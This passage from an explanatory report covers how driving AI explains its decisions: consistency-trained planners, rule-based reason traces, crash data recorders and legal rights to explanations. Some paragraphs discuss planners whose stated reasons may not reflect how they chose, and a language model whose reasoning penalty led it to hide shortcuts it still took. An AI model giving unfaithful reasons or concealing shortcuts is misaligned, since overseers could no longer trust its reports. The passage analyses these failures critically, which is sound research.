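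| Reward during training | Average path error | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Similarity to an expert's reasons | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The traces became much more consistent and accuracy fell slightly, but Pinocchio beat the next best method by only about four percentage points. Gemini supplied the labels that trained the critic and also scored the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect the particular way Gemini scores.

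In a harder test, the researchers used AI to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave both a correct reason and a correct path in 7.6 per cent of them, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, though the paper presents it as a 1.6-fold improvement. The gap was larger when only the path was judged, at 31.8 per cent against 15.4 per cent.

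Foutter and colleagues admit that consistency does not prove faithfulness. If a path depends on the reason, and the judge makes no mistakes, all five pairs must be consistent. But a planner could also produce consistent pairs by working out its path from the car's speed and the images, and separately writing a reason that matches. Pinocchio would still rate the pairs consistent, because its input is only the finished text and path. Training of this kind could even make an unfaithful reason harder to detect, since it removes the contradictions that would have made a reader suspicious.

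Google reported a related problem in October 2026. A penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a language model's written reasoning. This made the model mention fewer shortcuts, but did not show that it took fewer.

Rewarding agreement may have other drawbacks. Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what affected a car's behaviour and what would have happened in different circumstances. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 per cent correctly, worse than the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. A general model from the same family as its language component scored 70.6 per cent. The researchers suspect that the cause is the reward for matching reasons to paths, which could teach a model to write only about typical driving. They did not retrain any model to check this, and they counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which may have lowered Alpamayo-1.5's score.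 Still, passengers should not rely on such a model to answer questions like "What would you have done if the light had been red?"

### Reasons from a planner's own record

The other remedy changes where the training reasons come from. In BDD-X and NVIDIA's dataset, people or software wrote the reasons by looking at a drive from outside. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead took its reasons from planners that follow written rules, which can record each step of a decision as it happens.

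They used three such planners in simulation. One keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, another adds rules for changing lanes, and the third proposes several paths, rejects the unsafe ones and scores the rest. The researchers recorded what each planner checked and chose, without altering its decisions. They then removed details such as loop counters and sorted the rest under four headings. For the invented braking event, a training reason might look like this:

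| Heading | Content |
|---|---|
| Scene | Residential street, 30 km/h, route straight ahead |
| Constraint | Pedestrian 15.5 m ahead, moving into the lane |
| Candidates | Continue: rejected, collision. Steer left: rejected, oncoming car. Stop: safe |
| Decision | Stop four metres before the pedestrian |

A passenger could learn from this record why the car did not steer around the pedestrian, which the original braking log could not show. The record is also faithful to the planner, because it lists the steps that produced the path.

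No single planner handled every situation well, so the researchers chose the most reliable one for each of 59 types of situation. A model trained only on the planner with the lane-changing rules had an average error of about 3.2 metres, because that planner handles turns and junctions badly. A fairly small language model trained on 77,558 examples learned to write the reason and then the path.

The reasons improved the driving. With three cameras, the average error over the first three seconds was 0.47 metres without reasons, 0.28 metres with short ones and 0.26 metres with detailed ones. With eight cameras, it fell from 0.54 to 0.26 metres. Every version learned from the same paths, so the reasons must have made the difference. Most of the gain came from the short reasons, which give only what the planner decided, so a car might not need the detailed ones, which take longer to write.

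Gao and colleagues describe the link between reason and path as guaranteed "by construction". That is true of the rule-based planner but not of the network that learned from it. The planner rejected the left-hand path after comparing it with the position of an oncoming car. The network may produce the same sentence because similar sentences appeared in similar scenes, without having evaluated a left-hand path. A passenger would then hear about an alternative that the car never examined, in more convincing detail than an ordinary driving model would give. If a rule-based planner drives the car itself, its own record avoids this problem without the need for a network that imitates it.

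The researchers trained and tested the model only in simulation, and they compared its planned paths without letting it drive. The network also inherits the planners' blind spots. Most importantly, the researchers did not edit the trained model's reasons to see whether its paths would change. The KAIST method could test this by replacing "Steer left: rejected" with "Steer left: safe", subtracting the effect of a paraphrase, and measuring whether the planned path moves left.

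## Recorders and legal rights to an explanation, 2017 to 2026

Researchers can make a driving model record whatever they want to study, but after a crash on a public road, investigators and injured people have only the data that the manufacturer chose or was legally required to keep. Since 2017, regulators have drawn up rules on what automated vehicles must record, while courts and legislators have separately given people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. These rules barely overlap, because the recording rules do not require manufacturers to give laypeople reasons for a vehicle's decisions, and the rights to an explanation mainly cover decisions such as refusing credit.

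### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

Winfield and Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the machine's relevant internal states. They called it "ethical" because they thought that holding anyone responsible for an accident required first finding out how and why the robot had caused it. A draft standard that Winfield and others published in 2022 applied the idea to social robots, which interact with people. The draft covers sensor data, motor commands and control decisions, and is meant to help investigate near misses as well as accidents.

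IEEE approved the final version of its transparency standard, P7001, in December 2021 as IEEE 7001-2021. The standard sets a scale for each audience from 0 (no transparency) to 5. At level 3 for users, the machine must have a function that the user can start to get a brief, immediate explanation of what it has just done.

Buyers can use the standard to specify how transparent a new machine should be, and assessors can use it to grade an existing one. It sets no minimum level and compliance is voluntary, so a taxi company could score 0 for transparency to users without breaking any law.

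### What automated vehicles must record

Many cars already carry an event data recorder (EDR), but it provides a poor record of what driving software did. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) says that an EDR typically records only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags, so it may record nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The UN rule on these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, also excludes the vehicle's location, the date and time, and information about the driver. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that in a driverless car, the driving system "could be the only witness" of a collision.

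Regulators therefore created a second kind of recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Germany had already passed a simpler rule in 2017 requiring cars with automated driving functions to store the time and position whenever control passed between the driver and the software. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, was the first international rule to require a DSSAD. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads.

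*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) extended the idea to vehicles that need no driver, such as shuttles on a fixed route. It lists 17 occurrences that the software must record, including switching the system on or off, starting or ending emergency operation, detecting a collision, stopping to reduce risk, and changing lanes. For each one, the recorder stores a flag identifying the occurrence, along with its position, the date, the time to within one second, and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". The software version must also be identifiable.

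The "reason" field is the closest any of these recording rules comes to requiring an explanation, but the regulation does not define what counts as a reason. A manufacturer might enter a code for "obstacle ahead" or one for "pedestrian entering lane from right". The words "as appropriate" may allow the manufacturer to leave the field empty for some occurrences.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both require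 a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

The drafters had developed the recording duties in a separate guidance document, then moved them into an annex of each regulation, according to the *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN vehicle documents. GRVA is the UN working party on automated vehicles. The *DSSAD guidance document*, on the same site, summarises two kinds of data. The first is a list of time-stamped events, like the EU's. The second, which is new, is time-series data. When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, the vehicle must also keep repeated measurements from before and after it.

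| | UN Regulation 157, as adopted in 2020 | EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in 2022 | UN rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | On and off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, serious faults | Similar events, plus lane changes and messages to and from remote staff | On and off, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, fallback responses, collisions |
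| Data | Flag, reason, date, time, software version | The same, plus position | Time-stamped events, plus vehicle motion and sensor information around a triggering event |
| Interval | Single moments | Single moments | Single moments, plus a time series; images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after in the corrected draft |
| Access | Standard diagnostic port | Standard diagnostic port, subject to EU and national law | Electronic interface that follows a public standard |

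Images would be the most useful addition for a layperson. The draft that GRVA approved in January 2026 had a blank in its table of time-series data where it should have said whether images were compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction that entered "Mandatory" and set the interval at seven seconds either side of the event. The expert group on recorders had agreed to the correction.

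The correction probably became law, but the public summaries do not confirm it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) reports that the final version changed the "data recording specifications" but gives no details. It also reports that in May experts found the drafters had left out the agreed content of another working paper, which made revisions necessary. The agreed correction could also have been left out, so a lawyer who wanted to rely on the images would need to check the annex to Regulation 185 itself.

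### Which questions the record can settle

The invented car braked for a pedestrian and hit nobody, so a collision would not have triggered the time-series recording. Under the EU rule, the stop might still count as emergency operation, which covers events that need prompt action to prevent injury or damage. The entry could then look like this:

```
flag=START_OF_EMERGENCY_OPERATION   reason=OBSTACLE_AHEAD
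date=2026/10/14   time=14:32:07 UTC   position=[GPS]   software=[version]
```

The car's own log of the stop covers half a second, from the faint detection at 07.100 to the brake command at 07.600. A timestamp accurate only to within one second cannot separate those steps. The EU entry would show that the software was driving and reacted to something, but it would not identify the pedestrian unless the manufacturer had chosen a more specific reason code.

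Suppose instead that the car had hit the pedestrian at low speed, and that the 2026 rules applied with images included. At a steady 30 km/h, a car travels about 58 metres in seven seconds. This car braked before it hit the person, so the images would begin slightly less than 58 metres from the point of impact.

| Question | EU event entries | 2026 time series with images |
|---|---|---|
| Was the software driving? | Yes | Yes |
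| When did the car start braking? | To within a second | More precisely, from its motion |
| Was a person in its path? | Only if the reason field mentions one | Probably, from the images |
| Had the software detected the person? | Only if the reason field mentions one | Probably, if the record includes detected objects |
| Did it brake for the person or the van? | Only if the reason field is specific | By inference |
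| Why didn't it brake sooner? | No | In part |
| Why didn't it steer round? | No | No |

The expert group approved a definition of "detected objects" in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This suggests that the record includes some of what the perception system reported. If so, an investigator could compare when the pedestrian became visible with when the software detected them. The record might not include the detection at 07.100, when the software gave the object only a 41 per cent chance of existing, depending on how certain a detection must be to count.

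The last question in the table would remain unanswered because the guidance summary mentions vehicle motion and sensor information, but not predicted paths or rejected plans. Such a recorder would reach about level 2 on the IEEE scale for investigators. It would also meet part of level 3, because the event flags record some high-level decisions. Level 4 requires the reasons for those decisions, and the EU's reason field provides a small part of that.

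A seven-second recording would have covered every detection in the Tempe crash, where the radar first picked up Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. But many frightening events do not involve a collision. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The car hit nothing, so a collision trigger would have saved no images. The EU's event list would at least show that the car had sent a request and received a reply, though the recorder would not have to keep the wording of either.

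The expert group left near misses for a second phase of work, and in March 2026 it was still trying to clarify what the term means and how recording them would improve safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a European Commission analysis of one possible measure, time to collision. In its simplest form, this is the distance to a hazard divided by the car's speed towards it. When the invented software identified the pedestrian 15.5 metres ahead, the car was travelling at 8.3 metres per second, so the time to collision was about 1.9 seconds. A trigger set at two seconds would have saved the data from that stop, but one set at 1.5 seconds might not have.

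### Objections to the volume of data and to who may see it

Manufacturers and suppliers supported the global rules but objected to parts of the recording requirements. The European suppliers' association CLEPA warns in *Shaping the standard* that keeping "excessive or non-essential" data could raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and slow compliance.

The strength of this objection depends on how often the trigger fires. The event list itself is tiny: the EU regulation recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates to about six months of use. Images take up far more space. For a camera that produces between 479 megabits and 1.8 gigabits a second, one recording before compression would need:

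```
479 megabits per second × 14 s     ≈ 0.8 gigabytes
1.8 gigabits per second × 14 s     ≈ 3.2 gigabytes
```

A car could easily store the recording from a rare collision, even with several cameras. If a sensitive trigger fired once a day, six months of recordings would take between about 150 and 570 gigabytes per camera. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA (the international carmakers' association) and CLEPA argue that a trigger based on sudden deceleration in lorries and buses is too sensitive for storing time-series data over several months. They propose relying on detected collisions, together with the airbag system or a new independent trigger. This would save space but discard data from many near misses.

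The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told the vehicle safety regulator NHTSA that the draft would open DSSAD data to "authorized entities" without defining them or the legal process they would have to follow. It also feared that American litigants could obtain safety reports and recorder data through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other. It asked for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in court.

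The point about undefined access is good, since an injured person faces the same uncertainty as the manufacturer. The concern about lawsuits is less persuasive from a victim's point of view, because discovery may be their only way to see the evidence, and an exemption for safety analyses could exclude the part that explains the raw data.

GlobalAutoRegs' later *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes data that people can retrieve through a publicly standardised interface, whether the manufacturer stores it in the vehicle or elsewhere. In vehicles with manual controls, the display should also show when the automated system was switched on or off, although data protection law may restrict access to the times. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary of the draft, adds that manufacturers must supply information to help interpret the record.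 This information would help an expert decode the flags but would not explain the crash.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, GRVA agreed that the DSSAD's main purpose was to monitor safety and establish when the automated system was in control, and that liability was a possible but secondary use. Even so, who was in control can decide a court case. Chen and Hynd explain that if the record shows that the software was driving, the company responsible for it in Great Britain would be liable instead of the person on board.

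### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV at about 60 mph (97 km/h). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing near the SUV, and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who was with her.

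McGee was not watching the road, and he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. That account was simple, and his conduct supported much of it.

The car had also sent data to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then removed its own accessible copy. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it did not have this data, and that a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla later located a copy on its servers and denied hiding it. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the software had detected obstacles ahead but not braked or adequately warned McGee.

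That evidence let the jury consider what the software had detected as well as what the driver had done. On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

Jurors do not publish their reasons, and these jurors also heard evidence about how Tesla had designed and marketed Autopilot, so nobody can tell how much the data affected these figures. But the case shows why access to data matters before anyone starts writing an explanation. It was true with or without the recovered data that the driver was reaching for his phone. Without the data, though, the plaintiffs would have had much weaker evidence that the software had information about the danger and did not act on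 it.

The 2026 rules would not have covered this car, because they apply to automated driving systems and Autopilot required a driver to supervise it. A list of event flags would not have been enough for the plaintiffs' argument either, because they needed a record of what the software had detected.

### Explaining a decision about a person

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. The case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract that would have cost about €10 a month. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she might not be able to pay. She asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) guarantees to people subject to certain automated decisions.

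The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and in a form she can understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

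That suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, like those that Love and colleagues calculated for robots. For a credit check, it could be "With no missed payments in the past two years, you would have received the contract." The word "actually" excludes a plausible reason that the company did not use. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the court wants an explanation to be faithful as well as understandable.

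A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

By the same standard, neither the six-line braking log nor the neural network's weights would be an adequate explanation for a pedestrian. "The car would have braked sooner if its software had identified you sooner" might be. But the ruling does not give the pedestrian a right to that explanation. The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing of someone's personal data that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lawyer could argue that being hit by a car is a significant effect and that camera images of a person are personal data. However,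 a car that brakes for an unknown pedestrian does not evaluate them as an individual the way a credit check does, and the judgment does not deal with driving.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides a second right. Someone affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Three conditions limit it:

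- The organisation must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits.
- The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them similarly significantly.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

A car's driving software is not on that list. The list does include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes that category. Article 2 also exempts vehicles that need official approval before sale from most of the Act's direct duties for high-risk systems. Instead, the Commission is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. For now, an injured pedestrian in the EU would have to look to the recording duties in the vehicle regulations, which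 do not include a right to an explanation.

As a result, if a court used a listed AI system to help it interpret the facts of a crash, the pedestrian might be entitled to an explanation of that system's role in the judgment, but would have no equivalent right to one from the company whose software drove the car.

### What an injured person can demand

Compensation may not require an explanation. EU law lets an injured person claim directly from the vehicle's insurer, and in some countries the keeper of a car is liable even when not at fault. Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The pedestrian would not need to prove why the vehicle failed to brake, so the most important DSSAD entry for such a claim is the one that shows whether the system was switched on.

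Someone who wants the record itself has fewer options. Under the GDPR, an injured person in the EU can ask the company for a copy of their personal data, which could include camera footage in which they appear. The company normally has a month to reply. It may need the time and place to find the footage, and may have to protect other people in the images. The request would not cover data that is not about the person, such as the paths the planner rejected.

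Since 2017, German law has required the keeper of a car with an automated driving function to arrange for third parties to receive the recorder data if the car was in an accident and they need the data for a legal claim. After an accident, the data must be kept for three years instead of the usual six months. This gives the injured person a usable right to the data, but the data that the 2017 rule covers mainly shows whether the driver or the software was in control.

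The strongest EU provision is in a new product liability law, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an easily understandable way, if the cost and effort would be proportionate. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, but the manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption.

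This comes closer to a right to a plain explanation of a crash than C-203/22 or Article 86, but it depends on a lawsuit and covers only existing evidence. If the car did not record whether its software evaluated steering as an option, a court order cannot produce the answer, although an expert might find it by testing the software. Because the manufacturer would prepare the understandable version, the injured person would still need someone to compare it with the log.

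The global rules do not automatically take effect in the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own legal process how to incorporate a global regulation, and must give notice if it decides it cannot. Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. Federal law also treats the data in an ordinary crash recorder as the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. For a robotaxi, that is usually a company, so a pedestrian hit by one does not own the data.

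The company can refuse an injured American's request for an explanation. The remaining option is usually to sue and seek the data through discovery, as the plaintiffs in Benavides did. They also needed a forensic specialist, and the verdict came more than six years after the crash.
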